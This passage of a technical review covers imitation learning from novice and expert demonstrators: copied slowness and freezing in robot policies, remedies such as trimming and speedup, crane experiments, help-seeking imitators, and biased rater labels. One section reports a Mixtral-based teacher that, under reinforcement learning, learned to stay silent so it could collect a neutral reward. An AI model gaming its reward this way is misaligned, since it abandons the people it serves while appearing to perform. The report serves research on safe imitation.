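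Pooling also lowered success when both operators were experienced, so inexperience is not the only cause of the drop. Adding 40 demonstrations from inexperienced operators to 40 from experienced ones still helped as much as adding about 18 from experienced operators would have, but it is an expensive way to get that benefit. Inexperienced operators also take longer to record each demonstration, so building a whole dataset from their work saves money at the 25-second limit only if their hourly pay is less than a third of the experienced operators'.

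### Does the copied slowness protect anything?

On Square, the slow policies grasped repeatedly in three times as many runs as the fast policies, and they succeeded no more often even when given 100 seconds. They also achieved 26% fewer successes per unit of time. If their slow pace amounted to care, they should have lost the nut less often, or succeeded more often once they had plenty of time.

This evidence has two gaps. First, a policy that lowers the nut gently gets the same score as one that slams it down, so the scores would not reflect any protection against damage. Second, the inexperienced operators were both slow and unskilled. They might have fumbled even more at a faster pace, so their slowness may have helped without fully making up for their lack of skill. Settling that would require changing only the speed of the demonstrations.

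In *DemoSpeedup*, which aims to make robots faster, Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) observe that even people with over 100 hours of practice cannot steer robot arms as fluently as they use their own hands, because their view is partly blocked and they feel nothing through the controls. Much of the slowness in robot data therefore comes from the equipment, regardless of who operates it.

Their method tries to find the stretches where slowness matters. It works in four steps:

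1. Train an ordinary policy on the demonstrations at their original speed.
2. At every moment of every demonstration, sample many actions from that policy and measure how widely they scatter. The measure is entropy, which is low when the samples agree.
3. Label stretches with low entropy as precise and the rest as casual. The idea is that people can reach toward an object along many paths but can push a peg into a hole in only one way.
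4. Speed up the precise stretches, usually by a factor of two, and the casual ones by a factor of four. Then train a new policy on the result.

The researchers compared this with speeding everything up equally on two simulated two-arm tasks, passing a cube from one gripper to the other and inserting one block into another. These are the results for ACT, a common type of robot policy:

| Demonstrations | Cube: success | Cube: steps taken | Insertion: success | Insertion: steps taken |
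|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original speed | 72% | 291 | 21% | 452 |
| Everything 2 times faster | 80% | 167 | 27% | 242 |
| Everything 3 times faster | 47% | 126 | 7% | 163 |
| DemoSpeedup | 81% | 121 | 30% | 151 |

Doubling the speed did not reduce the success rate and may have raised it slightly. The researchers suggest that a shorter run leaves fewer chances for errors to compound, and that larger movements per step are easier to learn. Tripling the speed everywhere sharply reduced the success rate. DemoSpeedup was as fast as the tripled version but kept its success rate, because it avoided rushing the stretches that required precision. Half of the original slowness was therefore unnecessary, and the slowness worth keeping was in those precise stretches.

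Results from a second system support the same conclusion on the nut task, Square. *SAIL* (Ranawaka Arachchige, Chen and colleagues, 2025) leaves the demonstrations at their original speed and runs the finished policy faster. It slows down for "critical actions", which it recognizes by intricate motion or by the gripper opening or closing. On Square, it succeeded in 86% of runs when it returned to the demonstrators' speed for critical actions, and in 64% when it did not. On a task of putting away a mug, the figures were 72% and 44%. On three easier tasks, slowing down made little difference.

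On Square, the slow stretches eliminated almost all of the speedup, with the arm finishing only 1.18 times as fast as the demonstrators, compared with three times as fast without them. So on this task, the human pace near the rod did prevent failures.

But those demonstrations averaged only about 7.5 seconds. Policies that imitated robomimic's experienced operators had a median success time of 9.3 seconds, compared with 17 seconds for those that imitated inexperienced operators. The protective pace was therefore a quick operator's pace, and there is no sign that going even slower, as the inexperienced operators did, gave any further protection. An engineer who wants the robot to place the nut carefully can use demonstrations from skilled operators, who already slow down where care is needed.

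### How a pause becomes freezing

Unlike a slow policy, one that has learned to stand still may not finish the task. A policy can learn to stand still even when no demonstrator hesitated.

*From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* reports such a case on a robot arm that costs a few hundred dollars. One operator recorded 225 demonstrations of picking up a green ball and dropping it in a basket. In the typical recording, the operator didn't move for the first 2.8 seconds. A diffusion policy trained on these recordings never started moving in 106 of 110 30-second runs. After the researcher cut the idle start from every demonstration and retrained, the arm failed to start in only 15 of 150 runs, nine of them using policies trained on just 12 demonstrations. Successes rose from 3 of 110 runs to 49 of 150.

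The researcher tested the trimmed and untrimmed policies on different days, but a change in the equipment is unlikely to explain the difference. A newly trained untrimmed policy, tested alongside the trimmed ones, still failed to start in nine of ten runs.

Three other policies were trained on the same untrimmed demonstrations. SmolVLA, a model pretrained on many other robot recordings, failed to start in 94 of 200 runs. ACT and a larger pretrained model, π0.5, started every time.

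How far ahead each policy plans may explain part of the difference. Each predicts a *chunk*, a sequence of upcoming actions, and carries out some or all of it before using a new camera image. At 30 frames per second, the typical lead-in lasted 84 frames. The diffusion policy predicted 48 frames at a time, so for the first 36 frames of a typical demonstration, the whole sequence it had to learn was "stay". ACT predicted 100 frames, so most of its training sequences from the starting position included the moment when the arm left. This account fits SmolVLA, which predicted 50 frames, but not π0.5, which also predicted 50 and never froze.

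Faithful copying also does not fully explain why the robot stayed frozen. The diffusion policy carried out 24 frames of each chunk, so it made about 37 decisions in 30 seconds. In a typical lead-in, 60 of the 84 frames (71%) are followed by at least 24 frames of stillness. If the policy reproduced that frequency exactly and chose independently each time, the chance of staying still at every decision would be $0.71^{37}$, or about three in a million. The operator always started moving again after a few seconds, and a faithful imitator would nearly always do so too.

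Unfamiliar conditions seem to have contributed to the failures to start. The tests took place in dimmer light than the recordings, and when the researcher brightened the room, five of the untrimmed diffusion policies together started in 16 of 50 runs instead of two. Chance in training also mattered. Four SmolVLA models trained on the same 200 demonstrations, with different random seeds, failed to start in eight, seven, four and none of their ten runs each. An observer might have thought the first model very cautious and the last confident, although both had imitated the same person. The inertia problem in driving is similar.

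Robot arms can also freeze mid-task. *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation* examined nine simulated two-arm tasks, such as placing a glass on a rack. The human demonstrators tended to pause or barely move just before the difficult part. The main policy stopped in the same places and often stayed there. Idling occurred in 84.9% of its failed runs.

To test whether the arm stopped because the policy was split between two options, the researchers sampled several actions from the policy in each situation. The samples varied about six times less while the arm was idle than while it was moving. During the idle periods, the policy kept predicting the same tiny movement, so an engineer who uses disagreement among samples to measure uncertainty would have concluded that uncertainty was low.

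It is less clear that idling caused the failures. The researchers cut it to 3.5% of failed runs by filtering small movements from the training data and having the arm carry out 40 steps at a time instead of 20, but success often fell as a result. If idling had been the main cause of failure, removing it should have helped a lot. Much of it probably happened where the policy could not do the next step anyway.

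Pauses in the demonstrations don't explain all idling. In a real connector-insertion task, 90% of failures involved idling, although the policy had learned from a program that never paused. The likely cause was the change from simulated to real surroundings.

### What each remedy removes

Engineers have tried several ways to get rid of copied delay, and they remove different things.

| Remedy | What it removes | Main drawback |
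|---|---|---|
| Cut the idle lead-in | The wait before the first movement | Leaves pauses later in the task |
| Cut all near-still steps | Pauses anywhere | Can remove precise movements and necessary waits |
| Carry out longer chunks | Many of the moments at which the arm could decide to stay | The arm reacts later to changes |
| Speed up casual stretches (DemoSpeedup) | Slow movement where precision is not needed | Shortens a pause but does not delete it |
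| Run the policy faster except at critical actions (SAIL) | The same, without changing the data | Depends on recognizing critical actions |
| Nudge an idle arm | Freezing, after it has begun | May interrupt a wait that was right |

Cutting the lead-in is safest because nothing has happened yet that the operator could be responding to. Cutting still steps everywhere is riskier, and the risk depends heavily on the threshold. *SCAP* (2026) describes a strict rule that drops a step only if no joint turns by more than 0.0001 radians and the gripper barely changes. This removes true stillness, wherever it occurs and however brief. *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation* dropped steps with a combined change of less than 0.0015, or roughly four degrees per second at 50 steps a second. An arm lining up a peg with a hole can easily move that slowly, which the researchers suspect is why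 their filtered policies lost precision.

Longer chunks can make a robot less safe because they delay its reactions. ACT carried out all 100 of its predicted actions before it used a new image, so for up to 3.3 seconds it could not respond to anything that changed. It never froze at the start, but it also could not have stopped promptly if a hand had reached into its path.

DemoSpeedup has a different weakness with novices. It treats agreement among sampled actions as a sign of precision. If several novices hesitate in different ways at a delicate step, the samples will scatter, and the method may label the step casual and speed it up fourfold. It could make the opposite error with a lead-in, labeling it precise because everyone stays still. The researchers have not tested either case. They note that operators differ so much in speed that an engineer has to choose the speedup factors by hand.

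Using the gripper to find the delicate moments, as SAIL partly does, avoids that problem but misses some of those moments. Guo, Xue and colleagues tried a version of their method that protected a fixed period around every new contact or release, and it often did worse than the original policy. No new contact occurs while one block slides into another, even though that part needs the most precision. Withdrawing the gripper from beside a plate without knocking it over also needs care, and it involves no contact.

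The nudge is the only remedy here that changes neither the training data nor the policy. When the arm has been idle for a while, a rule moves it slightly back toward its starting position, and the policy then tries again. *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation* found that this raised success rates by an average of 4.4 percentage points in the simulated tasks and by 15 to 35 points on the real connector task. The rule suits a robot that works alone, but a robot that stops when a person is in the way should not have it.

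### Telling a useful pause from a useless one

The length of a pause is a poor guide to whether it is useful. In *CrafterDojo* (2025), a study of agents in a survival game, half of all recorded actions were "do nothing". The researchers removed those issued during sleep and every other run of fewer than 20 steps, but kept longer runs, such as waiting beside a stone that blocks a skeleton's arrows. Their agent's score rose from 95.5 to 97.7 after this filtering. On the low-cost arm, by contrast, the long stillness at the start of each recording was the useless part. The game study did not test removing the long waits, so it does not show that keeping them helped.

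The reason for a pause helps determine whether a robot should copy it. Sometimes the operator is waiting for something external, such as a hanging cable to stop swinging. The next movement is right only after that wait, so a policy that skips it will act too early. At other times the operator is thinking or judging a distance, and the resulting movement stays in the recording even if an engineer deletes the pause. A car trained on a learner driver's behavior needs to wait for passing vans as she does, but it doesn't need to copy her delay while she tries to remember which pedal is the clutch.

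People who steered a simulated robot for *MoMaGen* (2025) often paused just before grasping, because depth is hard to judge on a screen. One of the policies trained on their demonstrations received a three-dimensional scan from depth cameras, so it did not need this pause. The researchers cut any stretch in which no joint moved by more than 0.001 over five steps, because such stretches can harm policies with little or no memory.

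An engineer with a simulator can test whether a pause in a demonstration serves a purpose. The engineer first deletes the pause and replays the remaining movements. If the objects no longer end up in the right place, the task physically depended on the pause, so it should stay. If they do, the engineer trains one policy with such pauses and one without, then compares how they perform just after the point where the pause occurred. The comparison should count dropped objects, hard contacts and near collisions as well as successes, and its time limit should be generous enough that the slower policy doesn't look worse just for being slow.

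The same test works for slow movement if the engineer changes the speed instead of deleting something. If the success rate holds at twice the speed in one stretch of the task but drops sharply in another, the demonstrators' slowness helped in the second stretch.

Even a useless pause can show where people found the task hard. *SCAP* keeps the original timestamps of the steps that remain after trimming, so an engineer can find where every deleted pause was and have the robot slow down or call a person there.

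## Safety margins in situations the demonstrators did not show

Robots that copied the slowness of inexperienced operators gained no visible protection from it on the nut-and-rod task. In one of the earliest imitation experiments, however, slow operators were much better demonstrators than fast ones because their style left room for the imitator's errors. In a new situation, those errors may become too large for such a margin to protect anyone.

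### Slow crane operators made better demonstrators

In *Learning and understanding human skill* (Urbančič, 2001), six volunteers learned to operate a simulated container crane, which carries a load on a rope below a moving trolley. They did not know it was a crane. They saw six columns on a screen and pressed arrow keys to bring all six into a target zone and hold them there for eight seconds. Each person made 200 attempts, which took eight to ten hours. All six eventually succeeded, but those who avoided large swings were slower and more reliable than those who worked fast. Since everyone started as a beginner, the experiment compares bold novices with careful ones.

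Suc and Bratko (1999) report in *Modelling of control skill by qualitative constraints* that the slow, conservative recordings were "by far most useful" for training regression trees, which are decision trees that output a number, here the force to apply. The trees' main problem was that the load swung widely as the trolley neared its target.

A gentle style reduces this problem because the same timing error produces less swing. Suppose the load hangs on a 20-meter rope and one full swing takes about nine seconds. If the trolley accelerates steadily for exactly one swing, the load hangs still afterwards. If the acceleration lasts half a second too long, the load keeps swinging by about 2 degrees when the trolley accelerates at 1 meter per second squared, but by only 0.4 degrees at 0.2 meters per second squared. The fast operators could correct the larger swing with well-timed movements, but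 a tree that only approximated their timing could not.

The careful operators' margin transferred in that it absorbed some of the imitator's errors, but it did not extend far beyond the recorded task. Suc and Bratko say that typically well under half of the controllers trained this way worked, and that the working ones were brittle when the task changed slightly. Bratko lists the same weakness across early experiments with cranes, pole balancing and flight.

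A later method reversed the preference for slow operators. It learns the path the operator was trying to follow, and separately learns how the crane responds to forces. At each moment it chooses the force that should bring the crane closest to the path. From one run by the fastest operator, it learned this rule for the trolley's speed, $v$:

$$v = 0.902 + 0.090\,x - 0.0018\,x^2 + 0.050\,\phi$$

Here $x$ is the trolley's position, from 0 at the start to 60 at the target, and $\phi$ is the angle of the rope. When the rope is vertical, the rule sets the speed to 0.9 at the start, 2.0 near position 25 and roughly zero at the target. The last term speeds the trolley up as the rope angle increases and slows it down as the angle decreases, which damps the swing. The resulting controller finished faster than the operator.

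With this method, faster recordings usually gave better results. The controller could correct the swing itself, so it no longer needed a demonstrator who avoided it. In *Problem Decomposition for Behavioural Cloning*, Suc and Bratko say that learning the path and the machine's response separately has usually worked better than cloning actions directly. The value of a demonstrator's caution therefore depends partly on how well the imitator can correct its own errors.

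### Mistakes can teach recovery

Careful demonstrators rarely get into trouble, so they rarely show how to get out of it. Price and Boutilier (2003), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation*, summarize two findings from the early experiments. Conservative demonstrators generally produced more reliable imitators, but highly trained demonstrators who met only a narrow range of situations produced less reliable ones than people who made more mistakes. Price and Boutilier trace the second finding to the flight-simulator work of Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992), in *Learning to Fly*.

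The two findings are compatible if the useful mistakes are small and the demonstrator corrects them. Suppose learner drivers follow a straight lane. In the middle of the lane, they steer straight 95% of the time and drift toward the curb 5% of the time. Near the curb, they steer back 90% of the time. An imitator that always takes the most common action for its position copies the steering back but not the drift. An expert who never leaves the middle provides no examples of steering back.

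If learners near the curb steer back only 40% of the time and otherwise freeze with the wheel straight, the same imitator hits the curb. Recording more of their mistakes then adds mostly examples of the wrong response. An engineer can instead collect examples of recovery by starting a skilled driver half a meter off course and recording the correction. It also makes sense to keep untidy recordings that end well, since they contain recoveries.

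Price and Boutilier give another reason to be wary of very good demonstrators: they may perceive things the imitator cannot. For example, an experienced driver may pass close to a pedestrian after telling from his glance that he will wait. A car that cannot read the glance would copy the close pass without the information that made it safe. A novice who also misses the glance may leave more room, which would suit the car better.

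### A margin can be too small for the imitator

An imitator can match its demonstrator in ordinary conditions and still have less margin for error. *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?* (Enwerem, Baras and Belta, 2026) tested this with a simulated humanoid robot that picked up a small parcel, turned it 90 degrees and pushed it into a slot with 10 millimeters to spare on each side. The test varied the robot's speed only after the pickup.

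The demonstrator was a program that followed fixed waypoints. It produced 300 demonstrations at between half and twice normal speed, and the researchers trained imitators on the 297 successful ones. They ran every controller from the same 100 starting conditions at each speed. The three versions of ACT differed only in the random numbers at the start of training.

| Controller | Normal speed | 1.5 times normal | Double speed |
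|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted expert | 100% | 99% | 84% |
| ACT, version A | 100% | 91% | 53% |
| ACT, version B | 70% | 58% | 36% |
| ACT, version C | 62% | 44% | 14% |
| Diffusion policy | 68% | 73% | 54% |

A test at normal speed would have shown no difference between the expert and version A. At double speed, version A succeeded 31 percentage points less often than the expert, with an uncertainty range of 18 to 44. Double speed was the fastest speed in the demonstrations, so version A was less reliable than the expert even within the recorded range. At half speed, it succeeded 16 points less often than the expert.

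The expert's own errors help explain how this can happen. Just before insertion, its parcel was 2.2 degrees out of line at normal speed and 8.9 degrees out at 2.25 times normal speed. The final tolerance was 10 degrees, so an imitator that added 3 degrees of error would stay well within it at normal speed but exceed it at the higher speed.

Most of version A's failures at double speed were misalignments during insertion (35 of 47), but some may have started earlier. Enwerem and colleagues let each controller pick up the parcel and then moved the hand along the expert's path. The robot completed the task in 95 of 100 runs after the expert's pickup and in 64 after version A's. Small differences in how the hand held the parcel may have mattered, though the researchers could not separate their effect from what happened at the slot.

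More demonstrations improved success much less at double speed than at normal speed. As the number of demonstrations increased from 50 to 100 to 297, success went from 27% to 44% to 100% at normal speed, and from 46% to 44% to 53% at double speed. An engineer who stopped collecting data once success at normal speed reached 100% would have missed most of the remaining weakness.

The same thing could happen to a margin copied from a person. The learner driver who waits for a nine-second gap and needs seven seconds to cross has two seconds to spare. A car that copies her gaps but needs eight and a half seconds to cross has only half a second to spare. If a wet road adds one second to both crossings, she still has time to cross, but the car is half a second short.

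The study covers one simulated task, and its expert had no hesitation or caution for the imitator to learn. It shows how imitation can reduce a safety margin, but not what would happen to human caution in the same test.

### A guarantee relative to the demonstrator

Instead of relying on demonstrated caution, an engineer can build an imitator that becomes cautious when it is unsure what the demonstrator would do. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, the 2021 paper by Cohen and colleagues whose main idea appeared earlier, proves a safety result for such a system. The imitator works as follows:

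1. **List candidates.** It starts with many models of how the demonstrator might behave and gives each a weight for how plausible it is.
2. **Update the weights.** Whenever the demonstrator acts, it multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that candidate gave to the action, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.
3. **Make a shortlist.** It ranks the candidates and keeps each one whose weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and everything above it. With weights of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01 and an $\alpha$ of 0.05, it keeps the first three.
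4. **Underestimate and ask.** As explained earlier, it gives each action the lowest probability that any shortlisted candidate gives it, and with the remaining probability it asks the demonstrator to act.

If the shortlist includes the true model of the demonstrator, the probability that the imitator chooses an action by itself is never higher than the probability that the demonstrator would choose it. In an unfamiliar situation, the candidate models' predictions tend to differ, so the imitator asks for help more often, even if the demonstrator is not cautious.

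Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method with an imaginary travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. The imitator considers about half a million candidate models. At one point, the shortlisted models gave one choice probabilities ranging from 0.11 to 0.44, and the imitator used the lowest, 0.11. In 20 simulations of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per simulation, or on roughly 4% of the clients' requests, and no client left the agency.

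The main theorem concerns any bad event that has probability $p$ over $t$ steps when the demonstrator does everything. With the imitator in charge, the probability that the event happens while the true model stays on the shortlist is at most:

$$\frac{t^2 s}{\left(\log\dfrac{t^2 s}{27p} - 3\log\log\left(1+\dfrac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3p^{1/3}}\right)\right)^3}, \qquad s = |A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

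Here $|A|$ is the number of possible actions and $w$ is the true model's initial weight. The bound approaches zero as $p$ does, but very slowly. It does not cover the case where the true model drops off the shortlist at some point, which happens with probability at most $\alpha/w$.

The bound is far too loose to certify a real machine. With two actions, ten steps, $w = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, it falls below 1, and so becomes informative, only if the demonstrator's probability of causing the event is below about one in $10^{199}$. The theorem shows that very unlikely events must stay unlikely, but the travel-agent simulation gives a better idea of how the method might perform.

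The theorem also needs several assumptions. The true demonstrator must be among the candidates, which Cohen and colleagues admit is often unrealistic. Someone must choose an $\alpha$ well below $w$ without knowing $w$. An action must have the same effect whoever chooses it, so the theorem does not cover an imitator whose car pulls away more slowly than the demonstrator's. The demonstrator must also remain available, although the theory shows that requests become rarer over time.

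For data from novices, the most important limit is still that the guarantee is relative to the demonstrator's behavior. A learner who pulls out in front of a van at 2% of junctions has an 87% chance of doing so at least once in 100 junctions, and an imitator that does the same satisfies the theorem. Asking for help does not correct this, because the imitator asks the same learner, who may not have faced the situation before either.

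### Further training can remove the caution

Engineers often use imitation as a first stage and then train the system by reinforcement learning. To stop it from drifting into strange behavior, they penalize or limit its distance from the original imitator. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta) = \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}$$

The new system takes action $a$ with probability $\pi(a)$, and the imitator takes it with probability $\beta(a)$. Logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat. At the blind junction, novices wait 40% of the time, go 35% of the time, and make each of five different mistakes 5% of the time. If the reward favors short journeys, the new system may stop waiting and keep its other actions in the same proportions. This uses $\log(1/0.6) = 0.51$ nats per junction, so with a total budget of 10 nats, the system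 could stop waiting at 19 junctions.

The same budget lets the system amplify mistakes. The novices look only one way 5% of the time. Always doing so uses $\log 20 = 3.0$ nats per junction, so the system could do it at three junctions. If the demonstrators had been experts who did this once in a thousand junctions, it would use 6.9 nats and the system could do it only once. Exploiting novices' errors therefore takes less of the budget wherever the reward favors those errors.

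In unfamiliar situations, the penalty for departing from an imitator can be small even for behavior that no demonstrator showed. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, by Cohen and colleagues, proves this for an idealized imitator that considers every computable model. One such model predicts normal driving until it first snows, and then predicts whatever actions earn the most reward. Recordings made before the first snowfall cannot provide evidence against this model, so the imitator must keep giving it some weight. When snow comes, reinforcement learning can switch to the reward-maximizing behavior for a one-time penalty. The size of the penalty depends on the length of the shortest program that describes the event and the goal, and it does not rise with the demonstrators' caution.

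An experiment with the language model Mixtral showed part of this mechanism. The system played a teacher and was rewarded when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. When allowed to diverge from the original model by up to 20 nats per conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing either, so the teacher repeatedly received the neutral reward. Most of the divergence came from starting the silence. After that, silence was also likely under the original model, so continuing it added almost no divergence.

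A 10-nat budget had a weaker effect, but the teacher still fell silent fairly often. That budget is roughly enough to turn behavior the imitator predicts in one conversation in 22,000 into standard behavior. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering with silence in even that share of real conversations. The system had therefore stayed close to the imitator while moving far from the people the imitator was copying. Another model compared transcripts and rated the original teacher above the 20-nat version 89% of the time.

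They propose limiting the system's distance from the underestimating, help-seeking imitator instead. This imitator's probabilities never exceed the demonstrator's while the true model is on the shortlist, so a system within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the demonstrator. In 2024 they had no practical way to compute this imitator for a large model, so they could not test the idea. Several separately trained models might approximate the shortlist, but only if they include one for each plausible way the demonstrator could behave.

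### Asking for help in practice

Theory also suggests when occasional questions can be enough. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a system that cannot undo a disaster and learns only from a mentor's answers. It first proves that, in the worst case, a system that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would always have avoided one.

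Under two conditions, the gap between the system's total chance of avoiding catastrophe and the mentor's shrinks to zero over long runs, as does the rate at which the system asks questions. The mentor's policy must belong to a class simple enough to learn in ordinary settings, and the mentor's action in one situation must be nearly as safe in similar ones. The second condition fails if two situations look alike to the system but differ in ways that affect safety, as when a child stands just outside the camera's view.

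This guarantee is also relative to the mentor, because a system that perfectly matches its mentor has the same chance of avoiding disaster as she does. If a novice avoids disaster with probability 0.999 at each step, she has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without one. For an expert with a probability of 0.99999 at each step, the chance is 99%.

Practical methods need a rule for when the robot should ask its teacher. *ASKDAGGER* (Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues, 2025) has the robot show the teacher its planned action whenever its uncertainty passes a threshold. The teacher can approve the plan, demonstrate a better one, or relabel it. For example, if the robot planned to pick up the red block when asked for the blue one, the teacher can relabel the plan as a correct demonstration of "pick up the red block".

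The method also uses the teacher's verdicts to adjust the threshold. An engineer might want the robot to ask about 90% of the plans that would fail, so if 20 of 100 plans would fail, it should ask about 18 of those 20. The robot also asks about some plans at random, because otherwise nobody would learn how often the plans it is confident in are wrong. The method is better suited to decisions such as where to grasp an object than to movements that change many times a second.

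Luijkx and colleagues assume that the teacher is skilled. A novice who approves bad plans would add them to the training data and make the robot's uncertainty look harmless, so the robot would ask less often. Uncertainty can also mislead. The idle robot arms' sampled actions barely varied, so their measured uncertainty would have been low.

### Testing the margin

Enwerem and colleagues' design, which gives the demonstrator and imitator the same starting conditions, also works for changes other than speed. When the demonstrators are novices, the engineer should put a skilled person through the same tests, because an imitator that matches novices may not be safe enough.

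| Test | What to vary | Sign that the margin has transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Half, normal and double speed, then beyond the recorded range | Success falls no faster than the demonstrators' |
| Disturbance | Push the machine or object off course by increasing amounts | It recovers from pushes as large as those the demonstrators can handle |
| Rare hazard | Stage each hazard, along with a harmless scene that looks similar | It responds to the hazard with time to spare, given its own reactions |
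| Help | Have the helper answer promptly, late or not at all | It remains safe while it waits |

Each test should include several versions of the imitator trained with different random seeds. In the parcel study, an engineer who trained only version A would have thought the method was perfect at normal speed, even though version C failed 38% of the time.

The demonstrators' accident records are a poor guide to where the imitator will fail. At double speed, only version A failed in 42 of the 100 starting conditions, and only the expert failed in 11. The engineer should therefore examine individual failures as well as totals, and test the imitator on hazards that the demonstrators handled easily.

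Comparing accident rates takes many more runs than comparing success rates. A hundred runs without an accident are compatible with a true rate of about 3%. If novices have an accident at one junction in a thousand, the engineer needs about 3,000 accident-free crossings to be 95% confident that the imitator does no worse. Only completed crossings count, because a car that never leaves the junction has no accidents there. The engineer must repeat the runs after any further training, since it can remove the waiting that made the first set safe.

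## Training on the judgments of raters with different expertise

A system trained on people's labels of posts or comparisons of chatbot answers imitates those raters much as a robot imitates its operator, even though the raters don't steer anything. A rater can show caution by flagging a problem on modest evidence or by admitting that she does not know. Trained systems readily copy the tendency to flag problems and sometimes exaggerate it. The rater's doubt is often missing from the training data because the labeling form had no option for recording it.

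### Amateurs who flag more posts

Waseem (2016), in *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?*, had experts (feminist and anti-racism activists) and amateurs (crowdsourcing workers hired without any selection) label the same 6,909 tweets as racist, sexist, both or neither. The experts flagged 15.2% of the tweets as some form of hate speech, while the amateurs flagged 26.3% by majority vote. Of the tweets on which every amateur agreed, they flagged 14.8%.

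Like the non-routine mammogram readers, the amateurs seem to have differed from the experts in judgment as well as in readiness to flag. If their extra flags had come only from a lower threshold, they should have missed very little of what the experts flagged. But their majority vote agreed with the experts only modestly, with a kappa of 0.34, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Given how often each group flagged tweets, that implies the amateur majority missed very roughly a third of the tweets the experts flagged.

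Classifiers that used all of Waseem's features reached an F1 score of 90.8 with expert labels and 86.4 with amateur labels. (F1 combines how many cases a classifier finds with how often its labels are right.) Waseem concludes that systems trained on expert labels perform better, but each classifier was apparently scored on how well it predicted its own group's labels. Because the experts flagged less, a baseline equivalent to always answering "neither" already scored 77.8 with their labels, compared with 70.8 with the amateur ones. The result shows that the experts' labels were easier to predict, but it doesn't establish that training on them produced a better detector.

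Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that the threshold for labeling a tweet offensive shifted with the writer's dialect. In a set of about 25,000 tweets labeled by crowdworkers, tweets with more of the vocabulary of African American English were more likely to be labeled "offensive" (correlation of 0.42). Among tweets that the crowdworkers had not called offensive, a classifier trained on these labels flagged 46.3% of those in African American English and 9.0% of those in English more typical of white Americans.

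So the classifier flagged many tweets that its own raters had judged acceptable. Because the dialect helped predict the label, the classifier could reduce its loss by treating the dialect itself as a reason to flag a tweet, much as the driving network relied on the brake light.

Sap and colleagues then asked new crowdworkers whether tweets could offend anyone. For tweets in African American English, 42.5% of the answers were "yes" when the workers saw only the text, and 33.1% when they were also told the dialect. Some of the "yes" answers therefore came from missing information, which is easy to supply. The experiment doesn't show which answers were right, though, and the researchers assume that tweets are, on average, equally toxic across dialects.

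### Why voting keeps a shared threshold

Engineers usually collect several labels for each item and keep the most common one. Like sampling at a temperature of zero, this removes scattered mistakes and strengthens shared habits. Suppose raters judge harmless posts independently. On some posts, each rater has a 20% chance of flagging by mistake. On others, such as blunt jokes between friends, each has a 60% chance because all the raters have a low threshold for flagging.

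| Chance that one rater flags the harmless post | Majority of 5 flags it | Majority of 25 flags it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 0.04% |
| 60% | 68% | 85% |

Hiring more raters almost eliminates the first kind of false alarm and makes the second kind more common.

*Improving crowdsourcing for AI through cognitive-inspired data engineering* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that this happens in practice. Users of a medical labeling app judged whether images of white blood cells showed blast cells, which can be a sign of leukemia. One group answered yes or no, and another gave a probability. The researchers combined the answers for each of 300 images, half of which showed blast cells, and trained image classifiers on the results.

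| How the answers were combined | Blast cells labeled correctly | Healthy cells labeled correctly | Accuracy of the trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of 5 votes | 90% | 68% | 83% |
| Majority of 9 votes | 95% | 71% | 85% |
| Majority of all votes (about 62) | 98% | 78% | 90% |
| Average of all probabilities (about 52) | 100% | 77% | 89% |
| Average of all probabilities, after correction | 99% | 94% | 96% |

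Even with about 62 votes per image, the majority labeled more than a fifth of the healthy cells cancerous, because more votes could not remove a bias that most raters shared.

The correction in the last row adjusts each rater's answers separately:

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = a\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b$$

Here $p$ is the probability the rater gave and $q$ is the corrected one. A value of $a$ between 0 and 1 makes overconfident answers less extreme, and a negative $b$ lowers the answers of someone who sees cancer too readily. The researchers fitted both numbers to the rater's answers on images with a known diagnosis. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = -1$, for example, an answer of 80% becomes 42%.

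The correction reduced the false alarms from 35 images to nine and raised the missed blast cells from none to one. That improves accuracy, but if missing one cancer is worse than 26 unnecessary follow-up tests, the uncorrected labels are better to train on.

The app users, who leaned toward alarm, were not novices. Of the 75 who reported an occupation, 65 worked or studied in a medical field, and Epping and colleagues suggest that such people see a missed cancer as worse than a false alarm. In a parallel experiment, 360 minimally trained crowdworkers showed no overall lean in either direction. Their main fault was overconfidence: 28% of the images they gave almost no chance of showing blast cells did show them. The two experiments also used different rewards and feedback, so medical training may not fully explain why the results differed.

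### Expertise is a poor guide to who raises the alarm

Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, asked three groups, one of them medical experts, to find factual errors in chatbots' answers to medical questions. Other medical experts then reviewed the passages on which there was disagreement. Of the three groups, the experts flagged the fewest passages, and this was not because the other two flagged too readily.

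| Raters | Errors caught | Alarms that the reviewers confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 medical experts | 12% | 80% |
| 6 students in medical training | 22% | 89% |
| 6 AI researchers | 37% | 90% |

The AI researchers caught three times as many errors as the experts, and a larger share of their flags were correct. This may be because the students and AI researchers had to look up at least one source for each answer, while the experts could rely on memory. That explanation is more likely than a lower threshold for flagging errors, which alone would also have produced more false alarms. The groups also judged different passages, which were not randomly assigned, so the exact ratios mean little.

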